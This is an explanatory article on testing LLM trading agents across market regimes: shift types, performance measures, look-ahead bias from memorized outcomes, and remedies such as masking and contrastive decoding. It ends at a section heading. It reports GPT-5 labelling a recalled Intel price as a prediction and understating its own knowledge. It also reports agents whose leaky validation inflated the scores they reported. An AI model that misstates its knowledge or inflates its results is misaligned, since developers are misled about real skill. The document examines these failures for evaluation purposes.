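# Testing and maintaining LLM trading agents when the market changes between training and test periods

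## What trading agents learn from, and what changes between training and test

An LLM trading agent uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, to choose trades or to supply signals or code to the part of the system that chooses them. Developers build the agent with data from a training period and evaluate it on data from a separate test period, usually with a backtest, which simulates trading on past data. Markets differ between the two periods. For example, prices may swing more or less widely, shares that used to move separately may start moving together, and a kind of news that once lifted a stock may stop doing so. Interpreting a test result therefore requires knowing which dates the agent's training data covers and how the market changed afterward.

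### Three roles for the language model

In the most direct design, the LLM chooses the trades itself. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulates this design with $100,000 in starting cash and 20 large US stocks. Each simulated day begins at the market open. For every stock, the LLM receives the opening price, the current holding, its own recent trades and up to five news articles from the previous 48 hours. It can then request further data on the stocks it picks for a closer look, such as market capitalization, dividend yield and price-to-earnings ratio. Next, it decides whether to increase, decrease or hold each position. Ordinary code converts the dollar targets into shares, so a target of $5,000 in a stock that opens at $200 becomes 25 shares. If the decisions need more cash than the portfolio has, the program sends them back for revision. Once they pass, the simulation locks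 the new portfolio and moves to the next day.

The LLM can also turn text into numbers for another model. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) grouped each company's news and regulatory filings at the close of every trading day and had an LLM score each group for sentiment (from −1 to +1) and for materiality, novelty and contradiction between sources (each from 0 to 1). A separate small neural network uses the scores, prices, technical indicators and economic data to set the portfolio. Yang trained this network by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and shifts toward the ones that earn more reward. The LLM does not receive the portfolio or the outcome of any trade.

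In the third role, the LLM writes code. *QuantAgent* (2024) describes a system that takes a trading idea, such as one produced by another LLM, and writes a function that computes a signal from price and volume data. Only the function has to run on the trading day. If it loses money, the cause is a rule the LLM wrote earlier, regardless of that morning's news.

*Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 complete systems. All of them treat finding signals as a core task, but only three treat executing orders as one. A claim about "the agent" is therefore often about the signals it finds, which simpler software then turns into orders.

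### Four routes for past data

Past data enters an agent through pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the choice of prompt, and stored memory. Each has its own cutoff date, so the agent as a whole rarely has a single training cutoff.

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. These include news and market commentary, so the model may have memorized part of the history on which it is later tested. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the pretraining data contains little or nothing, and the cutoffs that vendors publish are a rough guide. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quizzed models on dated US economic and market facts. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff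 is December 2023. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) audited 15 models and found effective cutoffs up to eight months earlier than the vendors' dates. Starting a test at the earlier date is still not safe, since a model that fails a quiz about 2022 may have absorbed something useful about that year.

Fine-tuning continues an LLM's training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning can adjust the LLM's weights (the numbers inside the network) as well as those of a separate trading model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several cases, including Trading-R1 and Alpha-R1. Trading-R1 trains a model to write structured investment arguments and turn them into trades. Alpha-R1 trains a model to choose which factors (measurable predictors of return) to use, with realized portfolio returns as the reward. A model trained with that kind of reward only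 on a rising market has little chance to learn when to get out of the market. In Yang's system, reinforcement learning adjusts only the small network, which was trained on data from 2023 and 2024.

Choosing a prompt by its results on a set of data fits the agent to that data, even though no weights change. Yang had a second LLM propose rewrites of the scoring prompt and tried five of them on 769 company-day bundles from January 2025. The best one added three worked examples and scored +0.104 on a consistency-adjusted version of the information coefficient (defined below), against −0.024 for the original prompt. On February's data it scored −0.044, still better than the original's −0.212 but negative. Yang's validation period was the first half of 2025, so one of its six months was training data for the prompt. Yang also used this period to confirm how long the network should train.

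Stored memory consists of notes that the agent writes and reads back later. FinMem, a system in the survey by Ren and colleagues, keeps short-, mid- and long-term memories that fade at different speeds. FinCon, also in the survey, revises its investment beliefs by comparing more and less profitable episodes. In a hypothetical example from the survey, an agent reads an altered headline about an Nvidia upgrade on Day 1, stores the belief that the outlook is positive, and buys because of it on Day 3 and again on Day 5. Unlike the other things an agent learns from, memory normally keeps changing during the test. Developers can prevent this by running a frozen agent, one whose weights, prompts and memory they do not update until the test is over. Hua and colleagues warn that the memories of agents that search for factors can overfit to the market conditions in which the developers validated them.

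For Yang's system the dates work out as follows.

| Route | What past data shaped | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The LLM's weights | Before the model's release in July 2025 |
| Reinforcement learning | The small trading network | End of 2024 |
| Choice of prompt | The scoring instructions | January 2025 |
| Stored memory | Nothing; the LLM keeps no notes | None |

Only days after the latest date are new to the whole agent. Here those days are the second half of 2025, on which Yang ran the locked system once. The date can also change without any action by the developer, because vendors update the models they host, as Ren and colleagues note. Papers don't always report even whether the test data comes after the training data. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found a time-consistent split in 50 of the 80 tested systems they examined.

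### Measures of performance

The return over a test is the final portfolio value minus the starting value, divided by the starting value. It doesn't account for risk during the test, but two other common measures do.

The Sharpe ratio divides reward by variability. In its historical form, as CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* defines it, it is

(average portfolio return − average risk-free return) ÷ standard deviation of the portfolio's returns.

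The risk-free return is what very safe assets such as short-term government debt pay. Analysts usually annualize a daily ratio by multiplying it by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year. A portfolio that earns 0.05% a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05 and an annualized one of about 0.79. This method assumes one day's return doesn't affect the next day's.

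Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak. A portfolio that goes from $100 to $120, down to $90 and up to $130 has returned 30%, but its maximum drawdown is 25%, because $90 is a quarter below $120. The Sharpe ratio may not reflect a large drawdown, because it depends on how widely returns vary and ignores their order. The same returns give the same ratio whether the losses come in a row or are scattered over a year.

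Beta and alpha separate what the market did from what the agent did. Analysts fit a straight line to the portfolio's returns:

portfolio return above risk-free = alpha + beta × (market return above risk-free) + an error.

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. If beta is 0.5 and the market earns 10% above the risk-free rate, exposure to the market accounts for 5 percentage points of the portfolio's return. If the portfolio earns 7% above that rate, the other 2 points are alpha. In some studies, alpha is what remains after also removing the effect of other common factors, such as company size.

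The information coefficient is used to evaluate a signal before anyone trades on it. It is the rank correlation between the signal and the returns that follow. It equals 1 if the stocks with higher scores always went on to earn more, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Useful values are small. In Yang's training period, the best of the LLM's scores had an average coefficient of 0.040 with returns over the next five days. A signal with a good coefficient can still lose money if all the stocks fall. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether a signal helps with timing. A volatility index has the same value for every stock on a given day, so it cannot rank them, but it may help a trader decide when to hold fewer of them.

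All these numbers can differ between runs of the same agent. A seed fixes the random choices in one training or test run. Researchers average results over several seeds so that one lucky run does not misrepresent the agent's usual performance.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A market regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations behave in roughly one way. *How Regimes Affect Asset Allocation* (Ang and Bekaert, 2004) describes a typical contrast between regimes, in which international share returns become more volatile and unusually correlated when markets fall. Labeling regimes is part of test design, and two labels, calm and turbulent, are enough for now.

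Let x be what the agent observes before it trades, and y the return that follows. A distribution shift is any difference between the processes that produce the training and test data. In covariate shift, the distribution of observations, P(x), changes, but the distribution of returns that follows each observation, P(y | x), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes.

Take an agent that earns 0.10% on calm days and loses 0.15% on turbulent ones. In the training period 80% of days are calm, so it averages

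0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.15 = +0.05% a day.

Suppose only 40% of days in the test period are calm. The average return becomes 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.15 = −0.05% a day. This is covariate shift. The agent does as well on each kind of day as before, but it needs at least 60% calm days to avoid losing money. Now keep the share of calm days at 80% and let the gain on those days shrink to 0.02%, perhaps because other traders have started using the same signal. The average return is 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.15 = −0.014% a day. This is concept shift. The loss is smaller, but the agent would now need 88% calm days to break even, so a return to the old mix would not make it profitable.

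Covariate shift and concept shift also call for different remedies. For a modest covariate shift, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, suggest fine-tuning or giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new conditions. If the training data has no such examples, reweighting is impossible and the developer needs new data. After a concept shift, the old data may be misleading, so the developer has to collect new examples or find new inputs.

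Real shifts usually mix both kinds, and how much each contributes depends on how you calculate it. If the share of calm days falls to 40% and the calm-day gain shrinks to 0.02% at the same time, the average drops from +0.05% to −0.082%, a fall of 0.132 percentage points.

| Method | Due to covariate shift | Due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Change the calm-day gain first | 0.068 | 0.064 |
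| Compare gains on a shared mix | 0.081 | 0.051 |

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the decomposition in the first row. Cai and colleagues use the third, comparing old and new results on a blend that favors conditions common in both periods, here 64% calm days. They do this because old and new returns can't be compared for a condition that occurred in only one period. All three rows are arithmetically correct, so an analyst who reports such a split should name the method.

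Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on what the agent can observe. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists regime changes among the causes of concept shift, whereas the example above treats a regime change as covariate shift. Both can be correct, depending on which inputs x includes. Suppose the agent reads headlines and has no measure of volatility. The headlines look the same in both periods, but the average return after them falls from +0.05% to −0.05% because turbulent days have become more common. This is concept shift for the agent. If its inputs also included a reliable volatility measure, the same change would be covariate shift, which is easier to handle. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) reports that concept shift is also the less studied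 of the two in time-series data.

### What "stable" can mean

People who call an agent stable across markets may mean that its returns are similar in every regime, that its losses stay within a limit, or that its decisions change when they should. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Requiring similar returns across market regimes is the easiest standard to check and the worst one to use. An agent that keeps all its money in short-term government debt earns nearly the same in calm and turbulent markets, but it has no trading skill. Suppose a second agent earns 0.10% on calm days and moves to cash on turbulent ones, earning nothing. It averages 0.08% a day in a market where 80% of days are calm, and 0.04% where 40% are. It still beats a steady 0.01% from government debt in both markets, because it adapts its decisions to the conditions. Opportunities differ between regimes,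 so an agent can equalize its returns only by giving up gains where they are available or by taking more risk where they are not.

Some evidence from before LLMs suggests that changing decisions when the market changes can improve results. Ang and Bekaert found that regimes are hard to exploit in global share portfolios, but a strategy that switched with the regime still beat fixed allocations on data not used to fit it. LLM agents seem to have trouble adapting in this way. Ren and colleagues report that in FINSABER, a test covering 20 years and more than 100 stocks, LLM strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

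It is fairer to compare the agent in each regime with whichever of a fixed set of alternatives did best there. The agent's shortfall is called regret. Suppose an agent earns 12% in a rising market, where the best alternative, holding the index, earned 20%. In a falling market it loses 3%, while the best alternative, cash, earned 2%. Its regret is 8 percentage points in the rising market and 5 in the falling one, so it fell further short in the rising market, even though its raw return was higher there.

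Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a small example to show why the worst raw result can mislead. A model must choose one guess for the average outcome under two processes, and is scored by its squared error. One process always yields 0.1. The other is a fair coin that yields 0 or 1, so even the best guess, 0.5, has an expected error of 0.25. If the model can guess only 0.3 or 0.6, its worst expected error is 0.29 with 0.3 and 0.26 with 0.6, which favors 0.6. But nearly all of that error comes from the coin's noise. Compared with the better of the two guesses under each process, 0.3 adds at most 0.03 to the error, while 0.6 adds as much as 0.21. Turbulent markets are like the coin in that almost any strategy does poorly in them, so a developer who looks only at the worst regime may pick an agent that was lucky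 with noise.

Regret also has a weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang show with a counterexample. Under one process, two models have almost the same error, 0.5 for the first and slightly more for the second. Under the other process, the first has an error of 0.9 and the second 0.4. A third model has no error under the first process, which raises the other two models' regret there. As a result, minimizing worst-case regret selects the first model, despite its error of 0.9. Minimizing worst-case error selects the second, which is arguably the right choice. For a trading agent, this is a reason to set a drawdown limit as well as compare regret, because an agent can have low regret and still lose half the portfolio if every alternative does about as badly.

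## Checking what the model already knows about the test period

Comparing an agent's results across markets assumes that the agent traded without information about what happened next. That assumption fails if the LLM memorized part of the test period during pretraining. Researchers call the resulting inflation of test results look-ahead bias. Filtering the agent's news feed by date does not prevent it, because the information is in the model's weights.

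Suppose an agent whose model has a knowledge cutoff in 2023 earns 30% in a 2021 test and 12% in a 2024 test. The model may have memorized what happened in 2021 and had nothing to recall about 2024, or the market may have changed so that the agent's methods worked less well. If the market changed, new examples or inputs may help the agent recover, but adapting it cannot restore a return that came from memory, because the agent never had the skill its 2021 result suggested. Developers should determine which explanation is right before any other analysis, because memorized outcomes improve returns, Sharpe ratios and drawdowns, and every later step relies on those numbers.

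Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, spell out what a before-and-after comparison has to assume. They predict an outcome from a score that an LLM gave to a document:

outcome = d₀ + d₁ × score + d₂ × pre + d₃ × (score × pre) + an error,

where "pre" is 1 for documents from before the cutoff and 0 for later ones. A positive d₃ means that the score predicted outcomes better before the cutoff. This is evidence of memory only if the true relation between score and outcome was the same on both sides, an assumption they call cross-cutoff stability. Concept shift breaks this assumption.

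### Measuring what the model can recall

A developer can start by testing which dates the model recalls. FinDendro, a quiz by Qian and colleagues, covers 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026, including economic statistics, month-end prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve rate decisions. Each question has three or four possible answers. Many of these series barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating an old value. Qian and colleagues therefore count a numerical question only if last month's value would give the wrong answer, which excludes 47% of the numerical questions. Guessing then scores about 27%. They judge that a model's knowledge ends in the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. For a model that scored 81% on 2015–2020, the threshold would be 54%.

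The quiz also shows why it isn't enough to ask a model what it knows or to tell it to answer as of a past date. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 76% of the counted questions correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the facts. Within its knowledge window, it was right about 75% of the facts it reported not knowing. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. With the date set to December 31, 2020, for example, GPT-5 labeled Intel's closing price for January 2021 a prediction and picked the exact figure, $55.51. A backtest that relies on such an instruction counts recalled prices as forecasts.

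In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) use 200 questions for each month since January 2023. They fit a curve with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau, and take the first month on the low plateau as the boundary. This is a more cautious place to start a test than the middle of the decline. They repeat the estimate on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how far the date could move. They found significant relative declines in how well models ranked US assets past these boundaries, although the effects differed between markets and tasks.

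Quizzing a model about the test period doesn't establish that memorization produced the agent's profits, because a model that can give Intel's price when asked may not use that price when given a headline about Intel. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses one regression to test whether a model has memorized outcomes and another to test whether this affects its forecasts.

### The evidence in *Profit Mirage*

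Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, tried to measure the effect on trading itself. They ran five agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks from April to September 2021 and again from July to December 2024. The authors chose these half-years because the market rose by almost the same amount in both, 13.79% and 13.35%. They then calculated a decay rate:

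(result before the cutoff − result after it) ÷ result before the cutoff.

Total return fell by 50% for TradingAgents and by 72% for FinMem, with the other agents in between. Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%. The paper concludes that the agents were repeating memorized history.

The decay rate doesn't show whether an agent still beat the market. One that earned 60% in 2021 and 30% in 2024 would have a decay rate of 50% and a return more than twice the index's. Li, Zeng and colleagues state that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after its cutoff, but their own later comparison suggests otherwise. From July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents, HedgeAgents and FinRobot each earned more than buy-and-hold on all six assets: Apple, Nvidia, Tesla, BYD, Tencent and Bitcoin. On Nvidia, TradingAgents returned 59%, compared with 28% for holding the stock.

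Three further experiments support the memory explanation less firmly than the paper suggests. The altered-input test changed the news, prices or indicators on 30 important dates for each of ten US stocks between January 2022 and June 2023, and measured how often the agent's prediction stayed the same. One example lowered the revenue in Nvidia's May 2022 earnings report from $8.29 billion to a disappointing $7.64 billion and left the prices unchanged. Predictions stayed the same in 69% of cases for TradingAgents and 82% for FinMem.

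All these dates precede the cutoff, so the test has no later dates to serve as a control. If predictions stayed the same just as often on later dates, something other than memory would have to explain it, such as a habit of recommending large technology companies. Some of the alterations also give conflicting signals. In a Tesla example, the altered prices fall over five days instead of rising, but a momentum indicator called MACD becomes less negative, changing from −18.26 to −0.93, so an agent could reasonably keep its prediction.

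The study also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 on 2,000 questions about the same 18 months. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events. A price within 1% of the true one earned full credit and a price within 3% earned half. This is good evidence that the models had memorized much of the period, but measured accuracy depends heavily on the questions. When Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o choose stock prices from four options, it was right about 33% of the time, not far above guessing. Their questions run from 1999 to 2026 and so include months that GPT-4o could not have memorized. A developer therefore needs questions about the stocks and dates in the planned test.

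Li, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on data about 30 Dow Jones stocks from January 2020 to December 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55% to 77% for the other. But the test set covers January to June 2022, which is within the training period, so the gain only confirms that fine-tuning can store answers. On unseen data, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% of its earlier level. They give no dates for the unseen data, so this fall has the same two possible causes as the fall in returns.

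Their remedy, FactFin, has the LLM write a trading rule as code instead of choosing trades. One component turns news and market data into numbers for the rule to use. A search procedure generates variations of the rule, making more attempts with those that have scored well. Finally, a simulator alters the market data and favors rules whose decisions change in response. FactFin earned more than all nine rival systems on each of the six assets. On Apple, it gained 37%, while buy-and-hold lost 3%.

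These returns are poor evidence that FactFin removes memory. On Apple, the code writer alone returned 9%. Adding the news and market numbers raised this to 13%, then adding the search raised it to 28% and adding the simulator raised it to 37%, so the largest gain came from searching for a profitable rule. Li, Zeng and colleagues describe the data that scored the rules only as "evaluation datasets" and give no dates, so the search may have used part of the test year. FactFin's predictions stayed the same in only 24% to 34% of altered cases, but the simulator selects rules whose predictions change when the inputs change. A rule that reacted to every random change would also score well on this measure.

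### Subtracting the change in other strategies

Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, used the same two half-years and added something that *Profit Mirage* lacks: simple strategies that involve no LLM. The agents ran in AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading framework, and rebalanced monthly among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Buying and holding these five stocks returned 25.32% in the 2021 period and 24.75% in the 2024 period. Benhenda calls the agent's return minus the buy-and-hold return alpha, although it doesn't adjust for beta, and defines alpha decay as

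alpha in 2024 − alpha in 2021.

Three of the models, called Pitinf, are commercial and have an effective cutoff of January 2020, so neither period should be in their training data. The table gives alpha in percentage points.

| Model or strategy | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
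| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.44 | +3.29 | +0.85 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
| Momentum (buys recent winners) | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
| Mean reversion (buys recent losers) | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Moving averages (follows trends) | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |
| Random daily weights | −13.89 | −24.19 | −10.30 |

The contrast between the ordinary models and the date-limited ones fits the memory explanation. The simple strategies have no memory, so their changes show how much the market contributed. Those changes range from −10.78 to +9.94 points, even though buy-and-hold earned nearly the same in both periods. Two periods with similar index returns can therefore still differ in what makes a strategy profitable.

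The mean-reversion strategy's total return fell from 20.70% to 9.35%, a decay rate of 55%. This is within the 50% to 72% range that *Profit Mirage* attributes to leaked information. The two studies traded different sets of stocks, so the result doesn't refute that explanation, but it shows that returns can fall this much without any memory of the test period.

A better estimate subtracts the change in a comparable strategy from the change in the agent:

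(agent in 2024 − agent in 2021) − (strategy in 2024 − strategy in 2021).

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without memory, the agent's result would have changed as much as the strategy's did, and it attributes the rest of the agent's change to memory. For Llama 3.1 70B compared with momentum, the estimate is −15.25 − (−2.21) = −13.04 points. The next table applies the formula to Benhenda's results with four comparisons.

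| Model | Momentum | Mean reversion | Moving averages | Pitinf-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −15.02 | −6.45 | −27.17 | −18.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −13.04 | −4.47 | −25.19 | −16.55 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | −19.56 | −10.99 | −31.71 | −23.07 |

Every estimate is negative, which suggests some loss of memory, but the size is very uncertain. For Llama 3.1 70B it ranges from 4 to 25 points depending on the comparison strategy, so a developer who picks the strategy after seeing the results can largely determine the answer. The developer should instead choose it in advance, picking the strategy whose holdings most resemble the agent's. Calculating the same difference between two periods before the cutoff also helps. The model can draw on memory in both, so an estimate far from zero there indicates how much error the method itself produces.

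The date-limited model, Pitinf-Small, is a weak comparison even though it reads the same inputs and follows the same steps as the other models in the framework. It earned within 0.3 points of buy-and-hold in both periods, and an agent that roughly holds the index has stable alpha whether or not it has memorized the test period. Benhenda also ran only one portfolio per model in each period, with five stocks from one sector.

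Benhenda lists July 2024 as DeepSeek 3.2's cutoff, and in the quiz by Qian and colleagues its knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024. The model may therefore remember up to half of the period that is supposed to be new to it, which would make the measured fall too small. Llama 3.1 may have the opposite problem and know too little about the period it is supposed to remember. In the same quiz, the knowledge of the closely related Llama 3.3 70B ended in mid-2021. If version 3.1 is similar, it could not have answered such questions about half of the 2021 period, where it beat buy-and-hold by 19 points. Either it retained something that the quiz doesn't measure, or part of that lead did not come from memory.

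Benhenda also argues that larger ordinary models decline more because they memorize more. DeepSeek's result fits this claim, but the results for the two Llama models don't, since the larger one declined less and did better in 2024.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same dates

Another way to separate the two causes is to test models with different training cutoffs on the same period. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4o on the months between their cutoffs, when only GPT-4o can have memorized the outcomes. Both models face the same prices and news, so a changed market alone doesn't explain why one does better.

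GPT-4o is also the more capable model, so the raw gap in returns reflects both memory and ability. A period that both models could have memorized gives a baseline for the effect of ability. Suppose the newer model earns 2 percentage points more than the older one in that period, and 7 points more in a period only it could have memorized. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives an estimate of 5 points for memory. This assumes that greater ability adds the same amount to returns in both periods, which may be false if one is much harder to trade.

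The comparison is stronger with many models whose cutoffs are spread over several years, because a market change affects all of them on the same date, while each model's memory ends at its own cutoff. *MemTrial* (2026) compares LLM-chosen portfolios with one that gives every asset equal weight. Of the six models with published cutoffs, five trailed the equal-weight portfolio after their own cutoff, by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points a month on the study's measure of utility. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, beat it by 0.08 points in the eight months after its training data ended. These results fit the memory explanation, but the gaps are tiny and Haiku's record is short.

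### Testing only after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to use only dates the model cannot have memorized. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Travel is Cheating*, built DeepFund, which feeds current market data to LLM agents as it arrives. In an experiment that cost about $100, nine models each managed $100,000 in five stocks from March 17 to April 17, 2025. Only Grok 3 mini made money, returning 1.1%, while the S&P 500 lost 6.91%. Seven of the nine beat the index, but most of them had much less exposure to the market, so this is weak evidence of skill.

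Even this design needs its dates checked, because Li, Shi and colleagues list four of the models as released in April 2025, after trading had begun. Three of the four have published cutoffs of January 2025 or earlier, so their training data should precede the test. The fourth, GLM-4-Air, has no published cutoff, and its release date does not rule out an overlap.

Dates after the model's cutoff are the most trustworthy for testing, but also the scarcest. Their greater drawback is the time a developer has to wait for them to include several kinds of market. DeepFund's test covered 24 trading days, dominated by one fall in the market after the US government announced tariffs, so it doesn't show how the agents would do in a long rise. Replacing the model with a newer one usually moves the cutoff forward, and the developer then has to start collecting usable test dates again.

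### Models trained only on earlier data

A date-limited model is trained only on data up to a chosen date, so it can be tested on older markets that it has not seen. For example, a model whose data stops in 2014 can be tested on the following decade. Ren and colleagues report a comparison of one such model, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with two unrestricted models. Each model ranked stocks for a portfolio that bought the top-ranked stocks and bet against the rest. The date-limited model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for the others. Its ratio was 62% and 54% of theirs, so at least that share of their apparent skill did not depend on memory. The true share may be higher, because the date-limited model may also have been weaker for other reasons.

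The main drawback of date-limited models is that they are less capable. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of leading LLMs. Their accuracy stayed between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs, about the same as guessing. Their failure to recall later facts therefore doesn't prove that the cutoffs were clean, since they couldn't recall earlier facts either. Backtesting such a model can show what a small LLM would have earned in 2018, but that is of little use to a developer who plans to deploy a large one. Pitinf-Large, with more than 500 billion parameters, avoids the size problem, but it is proprietary, so outsiders have to take its training dates largely on trust.

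### Masking names and dates

Masking hides company names, dates or both, so that the model cannot connect its inputs to a history it has memorized. It can be used with any model and any period, and benchmarks such as KTD-FIN rely on it. However, the model may work out what the mask hides, and the mask may remove information that a trader would legitimately use.

Wu and colleagues measured the second problem. They had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company conference calls and estimate the chance of a credit-rating downgrade over the next 12 months. All the transcripts in the main test came from after the model's cutoff, so memory could not have helped. Estimates from the original text predicted downgrades better than estimates from masked text. In a regression that included both, the masked-text estimate added nothing statistically significant.

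Their layoff example shows how this happens. An announcement that a company will cut 10,000 jobs is bad news for a retailer close to bankruptcy, but it may be good news for a profitable technology company controlling its costs. Hiding the name and number makes the two announcements read the same. Wu and colleagues also restored one kind of detail at a time. Restoring either the numbers or the names of companies and people recovered much more of the original score than restoring places. They attribute about 41% of the lost accuracy to the model citing different evidence or none, and the rest to the model reading the same passage differently.

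So a fall in performance after masking doesn't measure look-ahead bias, because part of the fall may come from lost information. Measuring that part requires a test on dates after the cutoff. When Wu and colleagues extended their data to the year before the cutoff, they found little sign that memory had improved the downgrade scores, so masking would have reduced accuracy there while removing almost no bias. Masking can also improve predictions. Benhenda cites a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in which hiding company names helped because general associations with a company had been distracting the model from the headline.

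Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, masked much more. Their agents received no news, only futures data in which each row described one unnamed instrument on one undated day. Each of the 178 features was sorted into ten bins, so an agent could tell that a value was in the top tenth but not how extreme it was. The agents wrote prediction models, tested them on a practice year and then staked virtual money on them over four further years. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents returned 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%. None of the agents beat the platform's benchmark model, which returned 28.2%.

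Masking makes this a much cleaner test of an agent's ability to build models from numbers, but it leaves out most of what an LLM brings to trading. An agent can't use what it has learned about central banks or oil supply if it can't tell a bond future from an oil future. The study has no unmasked version for comparison, so it can't show how much masking reduced performance. It also didn't test whether an agent could identify a period from the features alone, and a market crash might be recognizable even without its date.

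Masking did not fix two other problems in the study. Some agents validated their models on randomly chosen days. Each target covered 20 days of returns, so neighboring days had nearly the same target, and information about the validation targets leaked into training. In 26 of the 28 runs that did this, the reported information coefficient was more than 0.2 higher than the one later achieved, an error larger than the score of about 0.12 in good runs.

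The pattern in the practice year also happened to be the opposite of the one in the earlier history. Eight agents responded by reversing their predictions, and 24 of the 25 stakes they placed on reversed predictions lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 other stakes. The mask may have made this mistake easier, because a trader who knew the dates could have considered whether that year was unusual, while the agents had only the numbers.

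### Correcting the output as the model writes

The last approach leaves the inputs alone and changes how the model turns them into a decision. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose a method called FINCAD. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a raw score, known as a logit. FINCAD runs the model twice. One run receives the normal financial data. The other receives only the stock, the date and a prompt designed to bring out memorized outcomes. The corrected score is

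(1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory.

Here α is the strength of the correction, not a portfolio's alpha. Suppose the data gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which makes the probability of buying 73%. Memory of a later rise gives "buy" 3 and "sell" 0. With α at 0.5, the corrected score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for "buy" and 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for "sell", so the probability of buying falls to 50%.

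FINCAD sets α separately for each stock and date. It has the model complete a sentence about which way the stock went after that date and measures the model's confidence in its completion. If the confidence varies a lot between dates and is unusually high on this one, FINCAD treats the outcome as memorized and raises α. Confidence that is steady across dates looks more like a general opinion of the company, so α stays low.

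The test of FINCAD covered five large US stocks. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, FINCAD cut the final portfolio value over 2010–2020 by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's cutoff, it changed the average by less than 2%. A memory correction should produce this pattern, but the size of the cut doesn't measure memory. Before the correction, Qwen2.5-14B had earned less than buy-and-hold on all five stocks, and a method that simply made the agent hold less of a rising stock would also have reduced its returns.

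A comparison of 11 models gives more useful evidence. It ranked them by Sharpe ratio on an S&P 500 fund in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, then calculated the rank correlation between the two lists.

| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Hiding tickers and company names | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction not to use later information | 0.482 |
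| FINCAD | 0.846 |

Masking and instructions made the old backtest worse at predicting which models would do well later, while FINCAD made it slightly better. The averages come from overlapping groups of seven models, with one run per model, so FINCAD's improvement of 0.067 could be chance. One later year is also too little to tell whether the 2025 ranking reflects lasting skill or just that year's market conditions.

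FINCAD needs an extra pass through the model for every token generated. Li, Wang and Ma tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It can also damage unrelated abilities. At a fixed strength, it lowered DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on a set of school math problems by 21 percentage points. The method requires access to the logits, but many commercial models return only text, so developers who use them can't apply it as published. They have to choose between masked data, which may hide information the agent needs, and the short stretch of market history after the model's measured boundary.

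## Choosing test periods that cover different markets

A test can show how an agent handles a market change only if the test period includes one. Developers therefore have to label the market conditions in their data before they choose test dates, and the labels depend heavily on the rule used to assign them.

### Labels based on the index's return

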